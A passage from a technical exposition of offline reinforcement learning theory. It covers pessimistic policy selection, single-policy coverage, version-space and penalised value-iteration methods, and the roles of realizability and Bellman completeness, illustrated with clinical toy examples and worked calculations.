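For linear classes, Amortila and colleagues also prove a bound that partly avoids this problem. It uses an empirical version of $C^\pi_\phi$, which one can compute from the records, the features and the policy. The bound adds a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ to the error and assumes that $Q^\pi$ is exactly linear in the chosen features. One cannot check that assumption from the records for states they do not contain.

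Not knowing $C_\pi$ also rules out the most direct way to avoid requiring all-policy coverage, which is to subtract an error bound that depends on $C_\pi$ from each policy's estimated value and pick the policy with the highest result. The subtraction would keep poorly covered policies from being chosen because of estimation error. Jiang and Xie point out that this works when there is only one decision, but when the dynamics are unknown, we do not know how much to subtract.

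## Pessimism and coverage of a single good policy

### Two patients against a thousand

Suppose a clinic chooses between two treatments for each patient, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. This is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single decision and no later states, and each treatment is an arm. Doctors gave treatment A to 1,000 patients, of whom 600 recovered, and B to two patients, who both recovered. A greedy learner picks the arm with the highest average reward, so it recommends B.

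Hoeffding's inequality gives each of these averages a 95% interval that extends $\sqrt{\log(2/0.05)/(2n)}$ to either side, where $n$ is the number of outcomes averaged. This distance is 0.04 for A and 0.96 for B, so the lower ends of the intervals are about 0.56 and 0.04. A learner that ranks treatments by their lower ends recommends A.

The greedy rule gets worse as the number of rarely tried options grows. Suppose there are 20 treatments like B, each tried on two patients and each with a true recovery rate of 0.3. Each has a 9% chance of a perfect record, so the chance that at least one does is about 85%. The greedy learner then halves the recovery rate, even though it has plenty of data on A. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. Each average is correct in expectation, but the learner uses the same data to estimate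 the averages and to choose among them, so it tends to choose a treatment whose average is too high. All-policy coverage prevents this by requiring enough data on every treatment, including the bad ones.

### What a lower bound buys

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the best lower bound on its value. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound computed from the records, with $L(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every candidate policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest $L$. Then for any comparator policy $\pi_{cp}$,

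$$J(\pi_{cp}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_{cp}) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_{cp}) - L(\pi_{cp}).$$

The first step holds because $L(\hat\pi)$ is a valid lower bound, and the second because no candidate has a higher bound than $\hat\pi$. The loss is at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the comparator's value, which is no more than the width of the comparator's interval, or about 0.09 when the comparator is treatment A. The greedy analysis required coverage of every policy because the learner might overestimate the policy it chose, but that policy no longer appears on the right-hand side.

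The bound must be valid for every candidate policy, but it needs to be close to the true value only for the comparator.

Pessimism can still miss a better option. If B really cures 95% of patients, recommending A lowers the cure rate by 0.35, and two patients are too few to show that B is better. Jiang and Xie point out that two ways of being cautious, maximising the worst-case value and minimising the worst-case shortfall from the best option, can lead to different choices. With the two intervals above, a learner that minimises the worst-case shortfall would give B to about 42% of patients, chosen at random. Its shortfall would be at most 0.26, compared with up to 0.44 if it always gave A. The guarantees below mostly concern the worst-case value.

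### Scoring a policy by its worst consistent Q-function

With several decisions per patient, we need a lower bound on $J(\pi)$ that doesn't require the unknown coefficient $C_\pi$. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct one by asking which Q-functions the records have not ruled out. For a candidate $f$ and any function $g$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$, let

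$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(g;f,\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

This measures how well $g$ predicts the recorded reward plus the discounted value that $f$ gives the next state. If $f$ is the true Q-function of $\pi$, then $f$ itself is the best possible predictor. So if some other $g$ in the class predicts much better than $f$ does, $f$ is inconsistent with the records. The method has three steps:

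1. For each policy $\pi$, keep every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ for which $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(f;f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\hat{\mathcal{L}}(g;f,\pi) \le \varepsilon_0$. The functions that remain form the version space of $\pi$. The threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is of order $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n$.
2. Score $\pi$ by the lowest starting value $J_f(\pi)$ that any function in its version space gives.
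3. Return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the archive in the toy shock problem is large, but the doctors always waited. Every stable hour earns 1 and leads to another stable hour, so only functions that give a stable patient a value of 5 fit the data. The records also show how often waiting works, which fixes the value of always waiting at 2.5. They don't restrict the value of adding the drug. If the class allows any value from 0 to 5 for it, the policy that adds the drug scores 0 and the method recommends waiting, although adding the drug is truly worth 3.75. If we knew enough to exclude every function that gives adding the drug a value below 3, that policy would score 3 and the method would recommend it.

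For the comparator, any function left in the version space has a mean squared Bellman error of at most $2\varepsilon_0$ on the data distribution. The value-error identity and the change of distribution then work as they did in the basic error bound, and the score of $\pi_{cp}$ is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon_0 C_{\pi_{cp}}}/(1-\gamma)$ below its true value. Putting this into the inequality for lower bounds gives

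$$J(\pi_{cp}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{cp}}}{n}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\;\cdot\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the guarantee for the simple method with $C_{\pi_{cp}}$ in place of $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi$. The assumption that $C_{\pi_{cp}}$ is finite is called single-policy coverage, and it can be much weaker than all-policy coverage. In the deterministic tree with two actions and 20 steps, every data distribution has an all-policy coefficient of at least a million. But if half the recorded trajectories follow the best path and the other half come from choosing actions uniformly at random, the coefficient of the best policy is below 2, and the bound requires about half a million times fewer records.

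A version space can also contain models of the patient instead of Q-functions. The method then keeps every set of transition probabilities that explains the records nearly as well as the best-fitting set, and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them. In the 200 hours of toy records, the 95% interval for the drug's success rate was 0.53 to 0.89. If patients also became stable after 15 of the 60 unstable hours without the drug, the interval for waiting is 0.16 to 0.37. At the lower ends of these intervals, always adding the drug has a value of 3.4 and always waiting has a value of 1.9, so the method selects always adding the drug.

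### What the function class must contain

The two roles of the lower bound need different assumptions about the function class. For the score to be valid, the true $Q^\pi$ must stay in the version space of $\pi$. Realizability is enough for that, because no other function can predict the one-step update of $Q^\pi$ better than $Q^\pi$ itself, except by chance. The method therefore needs $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$ for every candidate $\pi$.

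For the score to be accurate, the method must also eliminate wrong functions. It can detect a wrong $f$ only if the class contains a $g$ that predicts better, and the best such $g$ is the one-step update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. The class must therefore be Bellman complete, but only for the operator $\mathcal{T}^{\pi_{cp}}$, because the guarantee depends only on the accuracy of the comparator's score. Xie and colleagues assumed completeness for every policy, and Jiang and Xie give the weaker version in their 2025 survey. The comparator need not be known in advance, because the guarantee holds for every candidate policy that the data cover and for which the class is complete.

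Realizability for every candidate policy is still a strong assumption. If the function class lacks the Q-function of one bad policy, all the functions left in that policy's version space may overvalue it. The algorithm can then select that policy, even if the data cover an excellent one perfectly. Enlarging the set of candidates therefore requires the class to contain more Q-functions, in addition to increasing $\log|\Pi|$.

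The 2021 analysis also allows for small violations of realizability and completeness. If the class misses the required functions by small mean squared errors $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}}$ respectively, the loss grows by about $\sqrt{C_{\pi_{cp}}(\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}})}/(1-\gamma)$, which does not shrink with more records. Setting the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ correctly also requires knowing $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$, which in practice one can only guess.

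### Penalising individual state-action pairs

The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues puts the caution into each step of the calculation. It works backwards through a problem with $H$ steps, starting from a value of zero after the last one. At step $h$ it estimates the one-step update from the records and subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - b_h(s,a).$$

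The algorithm sets negative estimates to zero, picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, and uses that value as $\hat V_h(s)$ when computing step $h-1$. With a small number of states, the penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data. Online algorithms add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration.

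If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair, with high probability, then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{\pi^\star}}\big[b_h(s,a)\big].$$

The proof compares the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ with the learned policy $\hat\pi$ using the value-error identity, which gives one Bellman-error term for each policy. Because the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, $\hat Q_h$ never exceeds its own one-step update, so the term for $\hat\pi$ cannot add to the loss. Along the path of $\pi^\star$, $\hat Q_h$ falls short of its update by at most $2b_h$, with up to $b_h$ from the estimation error and $b_h$ from the penalty. The bound on the loss therefore depends on how often the records contain the state-action pairs that $\pi^\star$ visits.

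The theorem puts few restrictions on how the records were produced. It still holds if doctors changed their practice as they saw more patients, provided that the next state and the reward depend only on the recorded state and action. This condition fails if doctors acted on signs missing from the records, or if patients belong to hidden subgroups that respond differently. Several agents can also compute the penalty from their combined visit counts, as Woo, Shi and colleagues (2024) do in *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

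With linear functions of features $\phi$, the penalty becomes $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records plus the identity matrix. The penalty is large for feature directions that rarely occur in the data. Subtracting it usually produces a function outside the linear class, so ordinary completeness is not enough. The analysis assumes that the class contains the one-step update of every function, including functions outside the class. Jiang and Xie show that a linear class satisfies this assumption only if the process is a linear MDP.

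The version-space method also requires less of the data. In the straight-line dose example, all consistent functions agree on the average reward of the policy that raises half the doses by one unit and lowers the other half, so the version-space score is accurate, whereas the step-by-step penalty is large at both new doses. For linear classes with few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs fewer records than that of Jin and colleagues by a factor of about $d$, the number of features. Its drawback is computation, since a literal version has to score every policy separately.

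### How many records a small problem needs

When the number of states $S$ is small enough to count visits, theorists know the exact price of pessimistic learning up to constants and logarithms. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage of the optimal policy by the clipped coefficient

$$C^\star_{\mathrm{clip}} = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^D_h(s,a)}.$$

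Clipping means that a pair the optimal policy visits very often needs no more data than a pair it visits with probability $1/S$. Suppose there are ten states, and the optimal policy spends 99.1% of its time in one of them and 0.1% in each of the others. If 91% of the records come from the main state and 1% from each of the others, always with the optimal action, the ordinary coefficient is 1.09 and the clipped one is 0.11. The ordinary coefficient is always at least 1, but the clipped one can be nearly as small as $1/S$ when a few states account for almost all of the optimal policy's visits. Li and colleagues warn that real data often lack this structure.

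With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, penalised value iteration finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from about

$$\frac{H^4\,S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{clip}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of actions does not appear, because the optimal policy needs only one action in each state. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm given fewer transitions than a small constant times this number, there are problems on which it misses the target with probability at least 1/4.

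Earlier analyses of penalised value iteration had $H^6$ in place of $H^4$. One extra factor of $H$ came from basing the penalty on the largest value the next state could have. Li and colleagues base it on the estimated variance of that value instead. The other came from splitting the records into $H$ parts to keep the steps independent, but two halves are enough. A more complicated method had already reached $H^4$, but only once the number of records exceeded about $H^9SC^\star$, where $C^\star$ is the ordinary coefficient of the optimal policy.

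The rate still requires a lot of data. For stays of 120 hours, the maximum in the vasopressin study, an error of 10% of the largest possible return requires about $12{,}000 \times S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{clip}}$ stays. That study used data from 3,608 patients to learn its rule. Much of the requirement comes from letting patients respond differently in every hour. If the transitions are the same in every hour and the discount factor is 0.99, the corresponding result requires about $10{,}000 \times S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{clip}}$ recorded hours.

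The constants in the proofs are far larger than these figures suggest. The finite-horizon theorem multiplies its penalty by a constant of at least 16 and the required number of trajectories by about 200,000. Li and colleagues set the penalty constant to 0.05 in their experiment, a gambling game in which a player with up to 50 dollars makes up to 100 bets, each with a 45% chance of winning. With a sample size of 50, penalised value iteration beat ordinary value iteration from every starting balance. Its error shrank in proportion to the sample size to the power −0.502, where the theory predicts −0.5. The records were spread over all balances, bets and steps, so the experiment tested pessimism with scarce data but not with whole regions missing.

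The algorithm runs without knowing $C^\star_{\mathrm{clip}}$, which may be impossible to determine from the records. Li and colleagues give an example with two actions at the first step, the second of which appears in each of $K$ trajectories with probability $1/K$. The ordinary coefficient is $K$ if the second action is better and barely above 1 if it is worse. With probability of about 37%, no trajectory contains the second action, and the records then look the same in both cases. As long as a pessimistic method's assumptions hold, its score for the chosen policy is a lower bound on that policy's value, but it doesn't measure how far the policy is from the best.

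### When the data do not cover the optimal policy

The version-space guarantee does not require $\pi_{cp}$ to be optimal. If the records do not cover the optimal policy, the learned policy still competes with every covered candidate. For any covered policy, the learned policy's loss against the optimum is at most the gap between the optimal policy and the covered one, plus the estimation error for the covered one. The tightest bound is the smallest such sum. In the toy records where the doctors always waited, the best covered policy is to wait, so the method loses 1.25 against the optimum however many patients there are.

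When the records come from a single behaviour policy, that policy always has good coverage, with a coefficient of 1, because its occupancy is the data distribution. If the candidates include it and the class meets the same conditions for it, the learned policy is worse than the doctors' practice by at most the estimation error. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that removes this error. It scores each policy by its value minus that of a fixed reference policy, in the worst case over all models consistent with the records, and selects the policy with the highest score. The reference policy scores zero, so the selected policy scores at least zero. If the true model is among the consistent ones, the selected policy is therefore at least as good as the reference. A hospital could use its current practice as the reference.

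Coverage can also be partial. A policy with 1% of its occupancy on a pair missing from the data has an infinite coefficient, but the error bound can still be useful. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues splits the comparator's occupancy into a part that the data cover within a chosen ratio and a remainder. The remainder adds error in proportion to its size and to how much the functions in the version space differ there. In the toy problem, where the maximum value is 5 and the discount is 0.8, a 1% remainder adds at most 0.45. The split appears only in the proof, so the bound holds for the best possible split and the user doesn't have to set a threshold. Some earlier algorithms require such a threshold, which is hard to tune with offline data.

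### What practical methods implement

Many neural-network methods are called pessimistic or conservative but do not compute the lower bounds above. Behaviour regularisation, a common approach, adds a penalty on $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)\big)$ to a standard algorithm, which keeps the learned policy's actions close to those in the records. The penalty controls action probabilities, but the guarantees depend on occupancies.

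Two problems show the difference. In both, the recorded actions were chosen by coin flip, and the policy to be judged always takes the first action. Its action ratio is therefore 2 at every step, and the penalty is $\log 2$, about 0.69 per step. In the problem with only one state, the policy's occupancy ratio is also 2, so the records cover it well. In the 20-step tree, the occupancy ratio at the policy's final state and action is about a million. Since the penalty is the same in both problems, if it is weak enough to allow the well-covered policy, it also allows the policy that the records barely contain.

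A strict limit on the product of the action ratios would keep the policy safe in the tree. But importance sampling needs this same coverage, and the limit would also rule out the harmless policy in the one-state problem. A penalty on the logarithm of the ratios is also weak, since a trajectory ratio of a million adds only about 14 to the total. Jiang and Xie cite 2024 work on training language models with human feedback, which found that such penalties alone do not keep policies within the data.

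Penalised value iteration adapts more easily to neural networks, because a network can replace the linear regression at each step. The penalty is harder to adapt, because it must bound the error at every state-action pair. A common shortcut treats the network's last layer as the features $\phi$ and uses the linear formula. This breaks the guarantee, because the formula assumes fixed features and exact linearity, and training changes the features. Better methods for measuring the uncertainty of ordinary regressions would apply directly to this penalty.

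Xie and colleagues give a variant of the version-space method that does not search through all policies. It starts from a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, it finds a Q-function that gives the current policy a low starting value while staying roughly consistent with the records. It then multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the Q-function's value for that action. For each new patient, it picks a policy at random from all the rounds and follows it throughout. This variant needs completeness for every policy it might produce, and its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$ for general classes and $n^{-1/3}$ for linear ones. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as many records for general classes and 8 times as many for linear ones, compared with 4 times for the original method.

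Finding the pessimistic Q-function is easy for linear classes. For neural networks, it means minimising over one network while maximising over another, which is hard to train stably. Practical implementations therefore use the usual regressions, each of which takes the value of the next step as given. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, these regressions determine the later values before the earlier ones, so pessimism about the starting value can no longer lower the later values it depends on, and the proof does not apply.

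For control tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, practitioners usually train a separate policy network, but both efficient algorithms assume that the action distribution can be chosen independently in each state. A single network has to trade off errors in some states against errors in others, and the right weights depend on how often the comparator visits each state, which is unknown. A policy that does well on average over the recorded states may therefore do badly in the states the comparator visits, even when the records cover them. In their 2025 survey, Jiang and Xie list an efficient method for separate policy classes as an open problem.

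## Realizability and Bellman completeness

The version-space method needs a function class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the Q-function of every candidate policy and is Bellman complete for the comparator. Fitted Q-iteration instead needs completeness for the Bellman operator that takes a maximum over actions. These assumptions have similar names but differ greatly in strength.

### The versions and how they relate

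If the class is finite or linear, each condition below also guarantees what the last column lists.

| Assumption | Condition | Also guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability of the optimal Q-function | $Q^\star \in \mathcal{F}$ | |
| Realizability for one policy $\pi$ | $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$ | |
| Realizability for every candidate | $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$ for all $\pi \in \Pi$ | $Q^\star \in \mathcal{F}$, if some candidate is optimal in every state |
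| Completeness for one policy $\pi$ | $\mathcal{T}^\pi f \in \mathcal{F}$ for all $f \in \mathcal{F}$ | $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$ |
| Completeness for the maximum | $\mathcal{T} f \in \mathcal{F}$ for all $f \in \mathcal{F}$ | $Q^\star \in \mathcal{F}$ |
| Completeness for every policy | $\mathcal{T}^\pi f \in \mathcal{F}$ for all $f \in \mathcal{F}$ and all $\pi$ | everything above |
| Updates of all functions | $\mathcal{T} f \in \mathcal{F}$ for every function $f$, in the class or not | everything above |

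With a finite horizon there is one class per step, and the update of a function in $\mathcal{F}_{h+1}$ must lie in $\mathcal{F}_h$.

Chen and Jiang explain why completeness implies realizability for a finite function class. Applying $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ repeatedly to any function in a complete class produces a sequence that stays in the class. Each application multiplies the maximum difference from $Q^\pi$ by at most $\gamma < 1$, so the sequence can't repeat a function before it reaches $Q^\pi$. Since the class is finite, the sequence must reach $Q^\pi$, which is therefore in the class.

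Two of the conditions in the table, completeness for the maximum and realizability for every candidate policy, do not imply each other. In the toy shock problem adding the drug is the better action, and $Q^\star$ has the values 3.75 for (unstable, add), 3.25 for (unstable, wait) and 5 for (stable, wait). The class $\{Q^\star\}$ is complete for the maximum, because $\mathcal{T}Q^\star = Q^\star$, but it lacks the Q-function of the policy that always waits, which has the values 3.5, 2.5 and 5 for the same pairs. Adding that function makes the class realizable for both candidate policies, always adding and always waiting. The class is then no longer complete, because the update of the new function has the values 3.7, 3.1 and 5, which match neither member. Che notes that the two conditions are also independent for linear classes.

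Completeness for every policy is much stronger than completeness for the maximum. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if each state has two distinct feature vectors, a linear class can satisfy the policy version only in a linear MDP. They also warn that some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for the policy version and others for the maximum. Realizability is weaker still, since a process in which every policy has a linear Q-function need not be complete. However, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that a small modification turns such a process into a linear MDP, which is complete.

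### What one extra function can do

In supervised learning, enlarging the function class can only bring its best function closer to the truth, though it requires a slightly larger sample. Enlarging the class can, however, break Bellman completeness, and the consequences can be serious even in the toy problem.

Let $\pi$ be the policy that always adds the drug, and let the class be $\{Q^\pi, f\}$, where $f$ is the poor guess from the earlier table, with values 4.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The class is realizable because it contains $Q^\pi$, but it is not complete because it does not contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, which has the values 3.3, 3.5 and 4.2.

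If we run fitted-Q evaluation from $f$ with unlimited records, each round picks the function in the class closest to the update of the current one, in mean squared distance weighted by the records. The update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is 0.243 from $f$ and 0.423 from $Q^\pi$, so the algorithm picks $f$ in every round and reports a value of 4.5 for a policy worth 3.75. This happens even though the class contains $Q^\pi$ and the records cover the policy well, with a concentrability coefficient of 2.5. Removing $f$ from the class would make the answer exact.

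Adding $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ to the class doesn't restore completeness, because the update of $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is missing too. For a stable patient, $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is 4.2, the next update gives 4.36, and each further update removes a fifth of the remaining gap to 5. The gap never closes, so no finite class that contains $f$ is complete. But it shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 20 updates, which is why approximate completeness is more useful.

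A better method would succeed here. With three state-action pairs, we could estimate the transitions and compute the value directly.

### A regression that diverges

The stuck iteration gave a bounded answer, but in a classic example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy the estimates grow without limit. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) works through the example in detail.

There are two states and no choice of action. Both states lead to state 2, and every reward is zero. The function class is linear with a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a weight $w$ gives the states the values $w$ and $2w$. The true value is zero everywhere, which the class represents with $w = 0$. Half the records come from each state, so no concentrability coefficient can exceed 2.

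One round of fitted evaluation goes as follows:

1. Both states lead to state 2, which currently has the value $2w$. The regression target is therefore $2\gamma w$ in both.
2. The new weight $w'$ minimises $(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2$.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w' = 6\gamma w$, so $w' = \tfrac{6\gamma}{5}\,w$.

The weight grows whenever $\gamma$ is above 5/6.

| Discount factor | Factor per round | Weight after 50 rounds, starting from 1 |
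|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 1.188 | 5,500 |

No sampling error is involved, and each regression finds the exact minimum. The problem arises because the class uses one weight for both values. A regression on state 1 alone would set $w' = 2\gamma w$ to match the target with a feature of 1. This raises the value of state 1, and raises by twice as much the value of state 2, which is the next round's target. A regression on state 2 alone would set $w' = \gamma w$ and shrink the weight. The combined fit averages these two solutions, with state 2 weighted four times as heavily because its feature is twice as large.

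At a discount of 0.95, the iteration converges only if less than about 18% of the records come from state 1. Having fewer records from state 1 makes the algorithm stable, even though it worsens coverage of that state. Coverage measures how much information the data contain, not whether a particular iteration converges.

If the process itself generates the data over a long run, almost all of them come from state 2 and the problem disappears. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this in general for linear classes, as long as the states follow the long-run distribution of the policy being evaluated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point with a related example by Baird, in which several states lead into one. The true function is again in the class, and the iteration fails because the data come from a different distribution. The survey also notes that regressions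 on complete observed returns avoid the problem, because their targets don't depend on earlier estimates. Neither remedy is available in offline learning, where the goal is to evaluate a policy that nobody followed.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Asadi and colleagues write that divergence is rare even with complicated function approximators, while Jiang and Xie describe it as common in deep reinforcement learning. They may differ partly because Asadi and colleagues are describing the whole field, including algorithms that collect their own data and so stay closer to the stable case.

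Completeness would have prevented the divergence. The Bellman update of the function with weight $w$ is the constant $2\gamma w$, but the class contains no constant function except zero. If we add a constant feature, the class contains every function of the two states, and each round shrinks the largest value by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Replacing the feature by a constant also prevents the divergence, even though that class is no larger than the original.

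According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), the assumption comes from Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, which used it to control how approximation errors spread between rounds.

### Why the squared Bellman error is hard to estimate

One alternative to iteration is Bellman residual minimisation, which looks for the function with the smallest squared Bellman error on the data, $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]$. The true $Q^\pi$ has zero error, and the basic error bound requires only that the squared Bellman error be small.

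However, the records don't show $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, which is an average over possible next states. They show one next state for each recorded hour. The obvious substitute compares $f(s,a)$ with $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ in each record and averages the squares. Even with unlimited data, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big)\big].$$

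The second term is noise from the random next state. Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but it is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest loss. Here the noise depends on $f$ and is smaller for functions that give similar values to all the states a patient might reach next.

In the toy problem, we can compare $Q^\pi$ with a function $h$ whose values are 4.25 for (unstable, add), 3.55 for (unstable, wait) and 5 for (stable, wait).

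| Candidate | Estimated value of the policy | Squared Bellman error | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^\pi$ | 3.75 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| $h$ | 4.25 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.043 |

The sum is smaller for $h$, so the naive method chooses $h$ and overvalues the policy by 0.5. Data from more patients would not correct this error. The noise term is smaller for $h$ because the values $h$ gives a stable and an unstable patient are 0.75 apart instead of 1.25.

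Jiang and Xie credit Baird with identifying this problem in 1995. His solution, called double sampling, was to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, and to multiply the two differences $f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)$ instead of squaring one of them. Because their noise is independent, the product has the right average. A simulator can produce the second draw, but a patient's record contains only the next state that occurred.

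### A second function class

Another solution, which Jiang and Xie attribute to Antos and colleagues (2008), is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The noise term is the error that remains when the best possible predictor forecasts $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ from the state and action, and that best predictor is $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. The version-space method already subtracts it, using the best predictor in $\mathcal{F}$. More generally, we can look for the predictor in a second class $\mathcal{G}$. In the same notation, the estimate of the squared Bellman error is

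$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi) = \hat{\mathcal{L}}(f;f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\hat{\mathcal{L}}(g;f,\pi).$$

Bellman residual minimisation returns the $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest estimated squared Bellman error. With unlimited data, the estimate equals the true squared Bellman error minus the mean squared distance from $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ to the nearest function in $\mathcal{G}$. The estimate is therefore correct for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ only if $\mathcal{G}$ contains every $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. When $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{F}$, this requirement is called Bellman completeness.

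The example above shows both cases. Let $\mathcal{F} = \{Q^\pi, h\}$. If $\mathcal{G}$ consists of $Q^\pi$ and $\mathcal{T}^\pi h$, the estimates are 0 for $Q^\pi$ and 0.016 for $h$, and the method correctly selects $Q^\pi$. If $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{F}$, the function in $\mathcal{G}$ nearest to $\mathcal{T}^\pi h$ is $h$. The subtraction removes the whole error of $h$ along with its noise, so both estimates are 0 and the method cannot distinguish the two functions.

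A separate $\mathcal{G}$ makes the assumption more flexible. We can enlarge $\mathcal{G}$ without enlarging $\mathcal{F}$, so the set of updates that $\mathcal{G}$ must contain stays the same. However, the error bound then depends on $\log|\mathcal{G}|$ as well as $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. A related method estimates the Bellman error $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ directly, and its second class must contain these errors instead. Jiang and Xie show that either assumption can be converted into the other, so this method does not avoid completeness.

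For the version of residual minimisation with the maximum and $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{F}$, Chen and Jiang prove that if the lowest estimate is zero, the minimiser is a function at which fitted Q-iteration can stop. If the lowest estimate is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no stopping point and oscillates for ever, while residual minimisation still returns an answer.

### Where completeness holds

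In a linear MDP, the one-step update of any function is linear in the features, so the linear class is complete for every policy. If we know only that the right feature map is one of a given set, the union of the corresponding linear classes is also complete.

The second standard case is a bisimulation, a grouping of states in which two states may share a group only if, for every action, they have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all functions that are constant within groups. Chen and Jiang prove that this class is complete for the maximum exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. If it is, states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group, so the update of any function in $\mathcal{F}$ is also constant within groups. For the converse, they show that if the grouping is not a bisimulation,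 $\mathcal{F}$ contains a function whose update is not constant within groups.

The two brands of monitor in the earlier example form a bisimulation, since the brand affects neither the reward nor recovery. Grouping patients by a severity score is riskier, because two patients with the same score would need the same chances of reaching every other score under every treatment. A patient with kidney failure and one with pneumonia may well have different chances.

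Completeness can hold even when the dynamics are complicated. Jiang and Xie point out that if all rewards are zero, putting every state into one group is a bisimulation, whatever the transitions are.

Completeness also follows from knowing a finite set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that contains the true process. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the Q-function of $\pi$ under each model, and let $\mathcal{G}$ contain the update of each of these functions under each model. Then $\mathcal{F}$ is realizable and $\mathcal{G}$ contains all the updates it needs. Since $\log|\mathcal{G}|$ is at most $2\log|\mathcal{M}|$, the increase in complexity is small. Chen and Jiang conclude that learning with a class of models requires only that the class contain the true model. This is a stronger assumption than realizability of the Q-function, because a model must describe how every measurement changes, including those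 that don't affect the reward.

There is no comparable argument for neural networks. A wider network approximates any given update more closely, but it can also represent new functions whose updates it must then approximate. Yin and colleagues, whose theory covers smooth nonlinear classes including networks, avoid this circularity by making the stronger assumption that the class can approximate the update of every bounded function of the next state to within $\epsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ at every state-action pair. Trying several architectures cannot verify the condition either, because measuring how well a network fits $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ involves the same unknown noise term and requires another class that contains the update.

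### When the assumptions hold only roughly

No one expects a class to satisfy these conditions exactly, so the size of the error matters. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ be the smallest squared Bellman error of any function in $\mathcal{F}$, and let $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}}$ be the largest mean squared distance from an update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ to its nearest function in $\mathcal{G}$. Both are averages over the data distribution. With unlimited records, residual minimisation gives the following:

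1. The best function in $\mathcal{F}$ has a squared Bellman error of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$. Its estimate is no higher, because an incomplete $\mathcal{G}$ can only make the estimate too low.
2. The chosen function $\hat f$ has the lowest estimate, which is therefore at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$.
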